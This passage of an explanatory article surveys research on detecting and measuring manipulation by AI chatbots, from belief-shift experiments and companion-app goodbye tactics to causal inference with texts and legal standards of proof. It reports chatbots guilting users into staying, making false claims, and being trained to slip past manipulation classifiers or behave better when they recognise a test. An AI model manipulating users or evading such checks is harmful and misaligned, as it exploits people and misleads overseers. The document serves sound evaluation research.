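| **Policy: became surer** | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| **Policy: agreed to sign a petition** | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| **Policy: agreed to donate** | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Finance: changed sides** | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| **Finance: became surer** | 17% | 42% | 49% |
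| **Health: changed sides** | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| **Health: became surer** | 58% | 50% | 59% |

People "changed sides" if they started out against the chatbot's option and crossed the midpoint of a 100-point scale. The others "became surer" if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the chatbot's end, for example from 60 to 80.

The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure in public policy. In finance, the chatbot instructed to use cues made significantly more people surer of their investment, and in health it did significantly better on both measures of belief. The researchers also measured what people did about their choices, such as investing a bonus or giving one up for a trial of the supplement, and found no significant difference between the chatbots in any of the three domains. Sabour and colleagues also found that adding tactics to a hidden goal hardly affected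 people's decisions.

The policy result doesn't rule out an effect from cues. The 3- or 4-point difference in how many people changed sides has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the cues could have won over nearly one opponent in ten, or put a few off. The difference in wording was also smaller than it sounds. In a conversation with five replies, the chatbot told to use cues would have used them in about 1.5 replies on average, and the other chatbot in about 0.5. The rest of what people read was argument, and both chatbots argued for the same thing.

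In health, the cues may not explain the better result. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so we don't know how many the health chatbots used. People also rated the health chatbot without cue instructions as less knowledgeable than the other one (2.8 against 3.3 out of 5) and less helpful (2.7 against 3.2). Perhaps its instructions not to invent anything left it with little to say about supplements that the researchers had made up, which would have made it a duller adviser.

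### Cues may follow resistance

The researchers also checked which cues were associated with which outcomes in individual conversations. In the corrected version of the paper, which fixes an error in how the team filtered its data, people were less likely to move in the direction the chatbot was pushing if it had appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to do so if it had maligned other groups or made people doubt sources such as the news media.

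This might seem to show that frightening people backfires. But the researchers didn't decide at random which conversations would contain a fear appeal. The chatbot chose when to use one, and it may have done so when gentler arguments had failed. An invented example shows how misleading the result could then be. Suppose a chatbot talks to 1,000 receptive people and 1,000 resistant ones, and mostly saves its fear appeals for the resistant ones:

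| People who changed their minds | With fear appeal | Without fear appeal |
|---|---|---|
| **Receptive** | 65 of 100 (65%) | 540 of 900 (60%) |
| **Resistant** | 150 of 600 (25%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| **Everyone** | 215 of 700 (31%) | 620 of 1,300 (48%) |

The fear appeal added 5 points in both groups. Overall, though, people who received it were much less likely to change their minds, because most of them were already hard to persuade.

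The apparent success of maligning others could have a similar explanation. Someone who starts the conversation by complaining about politicians makes it easy for the chatbot to join in, and may already have been inclined to agree with it.

There is some evidence that the chatbot's wording depends on the person it is talking to. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models simulating users, the share of replies with cues rose from 30.3% to 64.5% for the chatbot with cue instructions, and from 8.8% to 22.3% for the one without. The researchers think this is probably because simulated users behave differently from real ones. But they could also prompt the chatbot more aggressively when no real person would read its replies, so the change in users may not explain the whole increase.

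The researchers also presented the correlations as exploratory and did not correct them for the number of tests. Testing all eight cues against four outcomes would have meant 32 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold they should expect one or two "significant" results even if no cue was related to any outcome. They left out the rarer cues, so they ran fewer tests, but one of the reported associations could still easily be due to chance.

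The study's other weakness is that its language model marked cues unreliably in difficult cases. The model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on replies chosen to be hard. Experts who labelled a small sample of these hard replies agreed only slightly with the model (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15) and no more than chance would predict with the lay raters (−0.05). Random labelling errors usually make a real relationship look weaker, so some cues could be more closely related to belief change than the study found.

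### Detection prompts and the size of belief shift

*The Hidden Puppet Master* tested existing detectors on conversations in which 1,035 people in the UK and the US asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Participants rated a related belief before and after 5 to 10 exchanges. GPT-4o then scored the finished conversations on nine measures, using prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation, deception and unethical persuasion. One of the nine came from MentalManip, the project with the film dialogues.

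Eight of the nine measures had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs shifted. Their correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.04, with MentalManip at −0.02. The ninth, a general rating from 1 to 5 of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of 0.137, so it accounted for only about 2% of the variation in belief shift (0.137 squared).

With 1,035 conversations, even a weak correlation of about 0.06 would have been statistically significant. But these figures use the *absolute* shift, which ignores direction. Someone who moves from 50 to 70 as the chatbot intends counts the same as someone who finds it pushy and moves from 50 to 30. The absolute shift also includes changes that occurred only because people were careless with the slider the second time.

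In this study, the odds that someone moved towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the chatbot had a harmful incentive. But the persuasiveness rating predicted how far people moved even less well when the researchers took direction into account, with a correlation of 0.095.

A detector could also identify manipulation perfectly and still fail to predict how far people are moved. Two of the study's six kinds of chatbot had no hidden incentive and gave balanced advice. If balanced advice shifts beliefs as much as manipulation does, the scores of a detector that always tells them apart will not correlate with the size of the shift. The researchers accept this. They describe the existing detectors as classifiers of language that may well be useful for finding manipulative tactics, and object only to treating them as predictors of the tactics' effects.

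The study's own data may offer a way around the problem of resistance. Before each reply, the software randomly drew three tactics, one from each of three families, and offered them to the manipulative chatbots, which could use one or none. The offers didn't depend on how the conversation was going, though the chatbots' choices may have. Researchers could compare people whose chatbot was offered guilt for its first reply with people whose chatbot wasn't. Any difference in belief shift, beyond chance, would come from the offer and not from resistance. The difference would probably be small, because chatbots would often ignore the offer and could use guilt later.

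### Predicting the shift from the transcript

The same researchers then asked four language models to predict each person's final rating. The models saw the initial rating, the statement the person had rated and the whole conversation:

| Prediction by | Correlation with actual shift | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0.46 | 14.3 |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 0.44 | 16.6 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 0.41 | 15.9 |
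| **DeepSeek V3.1** | 0.38 | 15.6 |
| **Always answering "no change"** | none | 15.7 |

These correlations are far higher than those of the detection prompts, but the errors are large. The root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to big misses, was 20 to 22 points on a 100-point scale. The last row of the table follows from the average shift, which was 15.7 points in either direction. Only GPT-4o did noticeably better than a program that always predicted no change, and Llama did worse. Many people in this study hardly moved at all. A model can roughly predict who will move more than others and still be wrong about how far they will move. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of all four and might do better.

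Even accurate predictions would not show that the effect can be predicted from the chatbot's wording alone, because the transcripts included the participants' own messages. A participant who writes "Fair enough, I'll open an account tonight" has largely revealed the result. The initial rating also helps with prediction, since someone who starts at 95 has little room to rise. To measure how much the chatbot's words contribute, researchers could repeat the predictions without the participants' messages, then with only the initial rating.

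Only DeepSeek's predictions improved much when the models were also given each participant's age, personality scores, values and other details. GPT-4o's correlation became slightly worse.

### Facts, true and false

Researchers can avoid the problem of resistance by choosing the chatbot's strategy at random. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), with nearly 77,000 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They gave each chatbot one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or presenting facts and evidence.

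Chatbots told to use facts and evidence moved people the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for chatbots told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appealing to people's moral values was less persuasive than that plain instruction. Strategies that led chatbots to make more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.76, but because there were only eight strategies to compare, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99.

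This 0.76 is not directly comparable with the 0.137 from *The Hidden Puppet Master*. The 0.76 was calculated from averages over thousands of conversations, in which most of the differences between individuals cancel out, while the 0.137 was calculated from individual conversations. The two figures therefore do not show that counting claims predicts belief shift more than five times as well as rating persuasiveness does. A count of claims might do quite badly at predicting whether one particular person will change her mind.

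When models made more claims, those claims were often less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the information strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that false claims made conversations more persuasive once they accounted for the total number of claims. They also told one model to make things up, which didn't make it significantly more persuasive. But that instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of whether fabrication makes a model more persuasive.

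Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later compared chatbots with human persuaders, including champion debaters, in a series of experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it became 4 points less persuasive and did no better than coached debaters. Shorter and slower messages differ in other ways too, but the number of claims was more closely related to persuasion than the number of words was.

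Emphatic wording didn't explain the AI's advantage. Earlier research had suggested that AI models persuade people partly through words that convey conviction, such as "absolutely" or "completely". In these experiments, the AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders and was still more persuasive.

People were poor at noticing when someone misled them. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims left people feeling they had learned a lot, just as true ones did.

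The eight cues in the DeepMind study don't include plain statements of fact, and a detector that looks for guilt, fear and false urgency would pass a calm reply containing ten statistics, four of them wrong. A fact-checker could find the wrong ones. But no one could have told from the number of cues or errors that such replies were the most persuasive, at least as measured by changes in people's political opinions immediately afterwards. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

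### Changing minds and getting people to act

Facts lose their advantage when the aim is to get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) had chatbots ask people in the UK to sign real petitions, for example on nuclear disarmament, by entering their name and email address on a separate website. In the second of two studies, the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots one of eight strategies. Some resemble entries on technique lists, such as stirring up emotion, having people imagine regretting not signing, and getting them to agree to one step after another.

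Every strategy worked. Presenting facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to increase support for a petition but the least effective way to get signatures. It raised the share of people who signed by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 20.6 for escalating commitments, 21.2 for helping people plan when and how to act, and 23.7 for all the strategies combined.

This is stronger evidence than the DeepMind study's correlations that emotional and social tactics matter, because the chatbots didn't choose their own strategies. But it isn't evidence about manipulation in particular, since emotion can be a fitting response to nuclear weapons, and people who plan when to sign a petition they already support aren't being manipulated. The differences between the strategies were also modest compared with the effect of having the conversation at all.

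The researchers found no significant correlation between how much a strategy changed people's attitudes and how much it increased signing (r = 0.18). With only eight strategies, a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so this result alone is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. But the correlation was only 0.05 in the first study, which compared 15 combinations of model and instructions. Attitudes also changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did, so a measure of belief change would miss much of the effect on existing supporters.

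### Replies to a goodbye

The best case for technique lists comes from companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner and often earn more the longer people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers used a language model to chat with characters in six popular apps, said goodbye after four exchanges and recorded the reply.

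Five of the apps replied manipulatively in 374 of 1,000 cases, or 37%. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did in 200. The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, including complaints that the user was leaving too soon, pleas not to be abandoned and hints that the user would miss something. Two researchers coded the replies and agreed almost perfectly, with agreement scores of 0.91 or higher for every app. Annotators usually agree far less about manipulation. Agreement was probably higher here because the situation is so narrow. The coders knew the user had just tried to leave, so they could easily see when a reply got in the way.

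They then tested five of the tactics in an experiment. After a 15-minute chat with a companion called Jessie, 1,161 people sent a farewell and received one of six fixed replies at random. They could leave at once or stay for up to 10 more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read either one of the same five manipulative replies or a shorter neutral one ("Okay. That's all for now"), and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app:

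| Reply to the farewell | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral goodbye** | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| **Hints at one more thing to say** | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| **"Grabs" the user by the arm** | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| **Demands an answer** | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| **Complains that it is too soon** | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| **Begs the user not to leave** | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

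All five tactics kept people in the chat significantly longer than the neutral goodbye did. Resistance can't explain this, because people received the replies at random. So these are tactics that people can recognise in text and that also changed behaviour.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the chatbot's hint that it had one more thing to say made them more curious but no more eager to continue for pleasure. It kept them talking as effectively after 5 minutes of chat as after 15. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back after a manipulative reply. About three quarters said again that they were leaving. Many were just being polite, and one responded to repeated pleas by reassuring the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

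How strongly people object to a tactic is a poor predictor of how well it works. The hint kept people longest without putting them off the app. Begging was the least effective of the five tactics and almost as off-putting as grabbing the user's arm. People rated all five replies as more manipulative than the neutral one, so they could recognise the hint as manipulative when they read it in someone else's conversation, but they didn't seem to mind it much.

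The DeepMind chatbots mixed their cues into long arguments, and even the one that wasn't instructed to use cues sometimes did. De Freitas and colleagues avoided these problems by changing a single reply and keeping everything before it the same. Their outcome, staying in a chat, is also much easier to change than a political opinion, since people can stay another minute without being persuaded of anything.

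However, their baseline may make the tactics look more powerful than they are. The neutral reply in the chats with Jessie wished people a calm and peaceful day, which closes the conversation, while the other five replies gave people something to respond to. A friend who answers "Bye! What are you cooking tonight?" would probably also get another message or two. Without a group that received a friendly question instead, we can't tell how much of the effect came from pressure or trickery. The study also tested only one message per tactic, so a different plea might have kept people longer. Hinting at one more thing to say is also a trick only if the companion has nothing worth saying.

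## Training a classifier or running an experiment under each definition

A company that wants to know whether its chatbot manipulates people could train a classifier on the chatbot's messages or run an experiment. The right choice depends on the definition of manipulation, because a classifier needs correct labels, and what counts as a correct label differs between definitions.

| Definition | What makes a label correct | Who can supply it | Is the text enough? | Experiment needed |
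|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Technique list** | The wording fits an entry on the list | Annotators | Usually, though some entries need background facts | None for the label, but one on an audience to learn whether the technique works |
| **Intent** | The speaker aimed to mislead, or didn't care whether he did | Someone who knows the speaker's aims, or who tests him | No, it gives only a probability | One on the speaker that changes what he stands to gain |
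| **Bypassing** | The message avoided the hearer's reasoning or made it go wrong | Researchers who study an audience | No, but it may help predict the result | One on an audience that varies the arguments, the disclosure or the truth of the claim |
| **Counterfactual** | The hearer ends up with a different belief or choice than under the baseline | Researchers who assign messages at random, and only as an average | No, but it may help predict the result | One on an audience, with a baseline group |

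Annotators often agree only moderately about techniques, but they can usually resolve their disagreements by rereading the text or improving the instructions. They can tell that a letter contains a guilt appeal without seeing how readers react to it. A few entries, such as feigned innocence, belong in another row because they depend on facts about the speaker.

If manipulation is defined by intent, the labels have to come from outside the text. A developer knows what instructions it gave its chatbot, and a researcher can run something like the commission test on an adviser. They can then train a classifier on messages from speakers whose aims they know. But the lying salesman and the honest one both say that there is arsenic in the well, and no amount of training will enable a classifier to tell identical sentences apart. If 30 of the 40 speakers who used that sentence in the training data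 were lying, the best it can do is assign the sentence a 75% chance of being a lie every time.

Under the last two definitions, the experiment has to come before the classifier. Researchers might measure how much each of several hundred letters influences its readers compared with a plain description of the same charity, then train a program to predict those results from the wording. The program forecasts what an experiment would find, and its forecasts depend on the baseline used in training. A program trained on comparisons with silence will give a good teacher a high score. For bypassing, the labels are less certain even before training, because people who reason badly can give the same results as people who reason well from false information.

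### Changing one feature and nothing else

To find out what guilt appeals do, researchers can compare letters that contain them with letters that don't. Assigning the letters at random makes the two groups of readers alike, but it doesn't make the letters alike. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2023), show that this can ruin an otherwise perfect experiment. In an invented example, 2,000 people each receive a random charity letter, and most of the letters with a guilt appeal also happen to name a particular child:

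| Readers who gave | Letter names a child | Letter doesn't | All letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With guilt appeal** | 344 of 800 (43%) | 66 of 200 (33%) | 410 of 1,000 (41%) |
| **Without guilt appeal** | 80 of 200 (40%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | 320 of 1,000 (32%) |

The guilt appeal adds 3 points in either kind of letter, but the simple comparison puts its effect at 9. Fong and Grimmer prove that the simple comparison is right if the letters' other features are unrelated to the guilt appeal or make no difference to readers on average.

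Researchers often can't be sure of either. Fong and Grimmer examined 51 articles from two leading political science journals that used texts in this way. In about two thirds of the 29 survey experiments, some other feature of the text could have caused the result, and nearly all used only one text per condition. For instance, Valenzuela and Michelson (2016) tested whether appeals to ethnic or community identity get people to vote. Their comparison message encouraged people to recycle. Only the message with the identity appeal mentioned voting or gave the election date, so the appeal, the mention of voting or the date could have raised turnout.

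Paired versions avoid the most obvious differences. If a letter includes the sentence "After all these children have suffered, could you really turn the page?", deleting it would remove the guilt appeal, but also the information that the children have suffered. It would be better to replace it with "These children have suffered a great deal, and a donation would help them." *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a difference within a pair that a researcher could miss. Two biographies of a political candidate both mention military service, but one adds that the candidate was dishonourably discharged. A researcher who recorded only whether each biography mentioned military service would treat them as the same.

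Researchers can check a pair by asking people outside the experiment to rate both versions for sadness, clarity and credibility, without telling them what the pair is for. The researchers should also count the factual claims in each version, since chatbots that make more claims tend to be more persuasive.

If the version with the guilt appeal is sadder, that may not be a problem, because sadness may be part of how guilt appeals work. Fong and Grimmer advise against adjusting for features that are consequences of the one under study, such as the harsh tone of a negative advertisement. This advice can be hard to follow, as their own analysis of Donald Trump's tweets shows. Republicans rated tweets that attacked the media or Hillary Clinton about 19 points lower than other tweets, on a scale from −200 to 200. Adjusting for whether the tweets used positive language reduced the difference to 15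 points. Someone who thinks hostile language is part of what makes a tweet an attack should prefer the unadjusted estimate of 19 points.

Even a perfect pair measures the effect of a guilt appeal in only one letter, and the same appeal might work differently in a longer or funnier one. Fong and Grimmer recommend writing many versions. In their experiment, people read two or three arguments for supporting protesters in Hong Kong. Some of the texts mentioned that the United States had made a legal commitment to Hong Kong. The researchers worded this statement in 100 ways, which made 555,660 possible texts when combined with the other arguments. Mentioning the commitment raised support by 5.2 points on a 100-point scale among 1,983 people in December 2019, and by 2.7 points among 2,072 people in October 2020.

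Texts about the commitment often mentioned dates around 1990, which might have influenced readers by making the issue seem long-standing. Because some versions gave a date and others didn't, the researchers could adjust for dates without running another experiment. After this adjustment, the effects were 4.7 and 2.5 points, so dates explained little of the result.

### Working from existing messages

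A company may already have millions of messages and a record of what users did next, and may prefer to use these rather than write new ones. In *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020) developed a method for using such data to answer questions like whether polite complaints get faster replies. They define the effect of politeness as how much reply times would differ if writers were told to be polite rather than impolite. But readers respond to how polite a complaint *seems*, so the method assumes that they perceive what writers intend.

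That is reasonable for politeness and perhaps for guilt appeals, but it is false for feigned innocence whenever the technique works, because the reader then believes the speaker is innocent.

The method also relies on a classifier to decide which messages are polite, and its mistakes make the effect look smaller. If the true effect is the same for every message,

estimated effect = true effect × (1 − *a* − *b*),

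where *a* is the share of flagged messages that lack the feature and *b* is the share of unflagged messages that have it. Suppose guilt appeals raise giving by 6 points, and a detector is wrong about 20% of the letters it flags and 10% of those it doesn't. The estimate will be 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 points. In tests with Amazon reviews and simulated sales, Pryzant and colleagues found that estimates could become unreliable once fewer than 80% of the labels were correct. GPT-4 Turbo didn't reach that level on the film dialogues in MentalManip, so a company using a detector like that could easily conclude that an effective technique was harmless.

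The formula holds only if the analysis also adjusts for everything else in the text that affects readers. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, explain why this is difficult. Analysts usually turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises its content and style, and compare texts with similar embeddings. A detailed embedding also records the guilt appeal, so letters with the appeal never have embeddings similar to those without it, and the two groups can't be compared. A cruder embedding allows the comparison but may miss other differences that affect readers, such as one letter naming a child. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, likewise found that a poor summary of the remaining language can bias the estimate, and they offer ways to measure how sensitive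 a result is to this problem.

Feldman and colleagues remove information about the feature from the embedding, then adjust for what remains. This gave much better estimates in simulations, where they had set the true effects themselves. They haven't shown that it works equally well with real readers.

They also used language models to write the texts, strengthening one concept inside the model as it wrote. This can quickly produce thousands of versions, but they warn that the change is rarely "surgical" and probably alters related features too. Text pairs written by a model therefore need the same checks as pairs written by a person.

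### Why nobody can test every message

Suppose we want to know whether one message moves people 3 points further than another on a 100-point scale. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, people's belief shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points. We accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 3 points. Each group then needs

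*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 22² / 3² ≈ 840 people.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a 3-point difference requires about 1,700 people across the two groups, well over the 1,035 who took part in that study. Detecting a 1-point difference requires nine times as many, or about 7,600 per group. Comparing 10,000 messages with a single baseline to detect 3-point differences would require more than 8 million people, and a popular chatbot can write that many messages in very little time.

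Testing single messages wouldn't be very useful anyway. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) describes an instructor who wants a course description that attracts more students. Hardly any two courses have the same description, and nobody would want to use the most successful one for every course, so the instructor needs to know which *features* of a description help. Similarly, a company can learn more from the effect of guilt appeals in general than from the effect of one sentence that its chatbot may never write again.

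Features are also much easier to test. With 100 pairs of letters and about eight readers for each version, the same 1,700 people are enough to estimate the average effect of guilt appeals. Using many pairs with few readers each gives a more precise estimate than the reverse. If the true effect varies from letter to letter with a standard deviation of 5 points, an experiment with ten pairs has a standard error of at least 5/√10 = 1.6 points, however many people read them. With 100 pairs, that minimum falls to 0.5 points. But the results are almost useless for judging any particular letter, because the standard error for a single pair with eight readers per version is 11 points.

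Researchers often don't know in advance which features matter, and if they search through hundreds, some will look significant by chance. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022) recommend dividing the data in two. Researchers can search one part freely, but must settle on a feature before using the other part to estimate its effect.

### Simulated audiences

Language models can simulate the audience at a fraction of the cost, and no one is harmed if the manipulation works. For the CogManip benchmark, Yue and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate a user with a particular personality and psychological weaknesses, who asked 13 AI models for advice in 1,000 situations. Each conversation lasted four turns. GPT-4o then scored the advising model on the 15 manipulation strategies and rated the user's independence of judgment from 0 (gave in completely) to 1 (fully independent).

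Users remained less independent when the adviser was more manipulative, with a correlation of −0.89. This seems to suggest that a chatbot's influence can be judged from its text, but no study of human audiences in the field has found a comparable correlation for manipulative wording.

One reason for the difference is that Yue and colleagues calculated the correlation from 65 averages, one for each model in each of five kinds of situation, rather than from individual conversations. A more serious problem is that the same model, GPT-4o, played the user and judged the conversation. If GPT-4o tends to treat emotional blackmail as powerful, it may give in to it when playing the user, then score the adviser as manipulative and the user as weak. The correlation could be high even if real people would have dismissed the blackmail. Fourteen people also scored some of the conversations, but GPT-4o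 had still played the user in them.

The results for particular tactics also give some reason for doubt. In CogManip, emotional blackmail had the strongest link with giving in (a correlation of −0.81). In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which used real people, participants were less likely to move in the chatbot's direction if it appealed to guilt or fear. Neither study assigned these tactics at random, so the results don't clearly contradict each other. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated user may lack the irrationality and complex resistance of a real one.

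A fairer test of simulation is whether a model can reproduce the results of an experiment on people. *The Hidden Puppet Master* came close by having models predict how far each participant's belief would shift, which they did with moderate success. For comparing messages, a model's average error matters more than how well it ranks individuals. Llama 3.1 70B predicted shifts that were 2.8 points too high on average, nearly as large as the difference that took 840 people per group to detect. This error would cancel out between two messages if it were constant, but Llama overestimated more when the chatbot had a harmful incentive, so it would have exaggerated the difference between harmful and prosocial chatbots. GPT-4o's average error was smaller, with predictions 1.3 points too low.

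Newer models may simulate people better, but until someone compares their predictions with new experiments, simulated audiences are most useful for deciding what to test. A company could try 1,000 letters on a simulated audience, then give real people the 20 that affected that audience most, along with 20 chosen at random. If the random letters worked just as well on real people, the simulation would not have helped the company choose which letters to test.

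### Classifiers trained on past experiments

The other substitute is a program that learns from measured effects. Researchers would train it on many pairs of messages, each labeled with the difference in effect between the two, to predict that difference for new pairs. Unlike the technique detectors, it could learn that a calm list of statistics influences people more than a guilt appeal does.

The labels would be very noisy. With 100 readers per version, the measured effect of a pair has a standard error of about 3.1 points. If the true effects vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 2 points, only about 29% of the variation in the labels comes from real differences between pairs, and the rest is chance. Even a program that predicted every true effect exactly would have a correlation of only 0.54 with the measured ones, so a good program could still score poorly. The noise matters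 less in training than in testing, because chance errors tend to average out over thousands of pairs.

A classifier trained this way learns what moved the people in those experiments, and another audience may respond differently. Suppose a plea for urgent action moves trusting readers 10 points towards a proposal and suspicious readers 10 points away from it. If 70% of readers are trusting, the average effect is +4 points; if 40% are, it is −2 points. A classifier given only the text has to give the same answer for both audiences.

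In the Google DeepMind study, results for Indian participants differed significantly from those for British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the health and policy experiments, Indians were more likely to agree to act on their choice but less likely to have become more confident in it. A program trained on changes of belief in Britain might therefore underestimate how much a chatbot affects what people do in India. Some of the difference may come from the materials, since the researchers used different policies and sums of money in each country.

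Results didn't carry over well between subject areas either. The chatbot was most effective in finance and least effective in health, and the researchers conclude that testing a model in one area isn't enough to judge its risk in another. A similar limit applies to their automatic cue detector, because they had checked its accuracy only on conversations about policy.

Sometimes the feature stays the same but the wording that expresses it changes. Egami and colleagues give the example of right-wing populism in newspaper editorials. In the United States, a program might look for affection for Donald Trump and scepticism about immigration, while in Britain it should look more for dislike of the European Union. Right-wing populism can be studied in both countries, but each needs its own program to detect it. The same is probably true of guilt appeals, which may refer to parents in one culture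 and to colleagues in another.

### When the speaker adapts

New audiences differ from old ones by accident, but a speaker who wants to get past a classifier will deliberately look for its mistakes, and language models make that search easy.

If a classifier catches 90% of manipulative messages, a scammer who writes one message has a 10% chance of getting it through. If he has a model rewrite the message 20 times and can test each version against the classifier, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, assuming the versions are independent. They won't really be independent, but he can also learn from the ones that are rejected. The classifier can therefore remain accurate on ordinary messages but rarely stop a scammer who can test his messages against it.

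Suppose a company trains its chatbot to sell subscriptions and penalises every message that a classifier flags as manipulative. Training will then favour messages that sell without being flagged. These could be honest advice, in which case the classifier has worked as intended, but they could also be guilt appeals in unusual wording or true statements that leave out the drawbacks. The number of flags falls in all these cases, so the company can't tell from the flags which has happened.

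CogManip offers some hints of this kind of substitution. Yue and colleagues suggest that safety training penalizes blatant tactics, such as flatly denying facts, but leaves subtler ones, such as vagueness and reframing how the user sees a situation. When they instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for emotional blackmail and for encouraging dependence fell by more than a point on a 10-point scale, but its scores for vagueness, reframing and tactical deception rose. The simulated user became more independent overall, so the instruction probably helped, and Yue and colleagues think the increases may reflect cautious phrasing more than harm.

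Tools for finding persuasive features make adaptation easier. Wibisono and Wang's method searches a set of texts for the feature with the largest effect on an outcome such as enrolment, then rewrites a text to have more of that feature without changing its content. This is harmless for a course description, but a company could use the same method to find the wording that best keeps lonely users talking, and the feature might not be on any list of manipulation techniques.

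If developers train a chatbot until it no longer sways simulated users, it may have become less manipulative, or it may only have dropped the tactics that work on those users.

Updating the classifier helps for a while, but it requires new labels. For techniques, annotators can label the latest messages. For bypassing and counterfactual change, researchers need a fresh experiment with the adapted speaker and a real audience. This is practical if they test the chatbot as a whole instead of its single messages. 840 people talk to the current version and another 840 read neutral information, and the difference between the groups includes the effect of whatever the classifier missed. The developers shouldn't then train the chatbot on the results and reuse the same experiment as a test. A chatbot that can recognise an experiment might behave better in one, so the conversations have to look like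 its conversations with ordinary users.

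## What courts and regulators accept as proof

Judges and regulators have long had to decide when they can condemn a message just by reading it, and when they first need to know how people understood it. Most of their experience comes from advertising.

### False claims and misleading ones

In the United States, the Lanham Act bars false or misleading statements in advertising and lets competitors sue over them, as Brewster, Rafter and colleagues explain in *Advertising Basics*. If a claim is literally false, a judge can compare the advertisement with the facts and needn't consider how consumers understood it. If the claim is true or ambiguous, a competitor who says it misleads people usually has to show how consumers understood it, typically with a survey.

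In 1982, Coca-Cola, which also sells orange juice, won a case over a Tropicana commercial that showed an Olympic athlete squeezing an orange and pouring the juice straight into a carton. Tropicana actually heated its juice and sometimes froze it before packing it. The appeals court held that the pictures themselves made a literally false claim, so Coca-Cola didn't have to prove that viewers had misunderstood them. A program that read only the script would have missed the claim made by the pictures.

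A dispute over antacid advertising that reached an appeals court in 1992 shows how much harder it is to win a case about a true statement. Commercials for Tums said that Mylanta contained aluminium and Tums did not. The makers of Mylanta complained that this implied aluminium in antacids was dangerous. Because the commercials never said so, the company needed evidence that viewers had understood them that way. The company lost because its survey didn't convince the trial judge.

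Such a survey also needs a baseline, because some viewers may have worried about aluminium before they saw the commercial. If 45% of people who watch it say that aluminium antacids are unsafe, and 30% say so after watching a version that doesn't mention aluminium, the mention accounts for only 15 percentage points. Even then, the survey measures what people believed, not whether they bought different tablets.

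### What the FTC can read for itself

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces a separate law and has more freedom to rely on its own reading. Under its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is "material", meaning likely to affect what they choose.

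The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was deceived. It also doesn't hold companies responsible for every misunderstanding, such as, in its own example, that of the few people who might think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. If an advertisement is aimed at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond. It might therefore object to a claim about a cure in an advertisement for dying patients but not to the same claim in one for doctors.

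Kraft challenged the FTC's methods after the agency objected to the company's advertisements for cheese slices. In the 1980s Kraft was losing customers to cheaper imitation slices, so it advertised how much milk went into its own. In one commercial, a mother says that imitation slices use hardly any milk but Kraft "has five ounces per slice", so her daughter's bones get the calcium they need. Kraft did use five ounces of milk per slice, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium. Most imitation slices contained about as much calcium as Kraft's.

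The commissioners watched the commercial and concluded that it implied two false claims: that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, and that it had more calcium than most imitation slices. They cited details such as the word "has", the repetition of "five ounces", the word "so" linking milk to calcium, and a picture of milk filling a glass to a five-ounce mark. This is somewhat like marking cues from a list of techniques, but the commissioners were judging the overall impression and knew how much calcium the slices contained.

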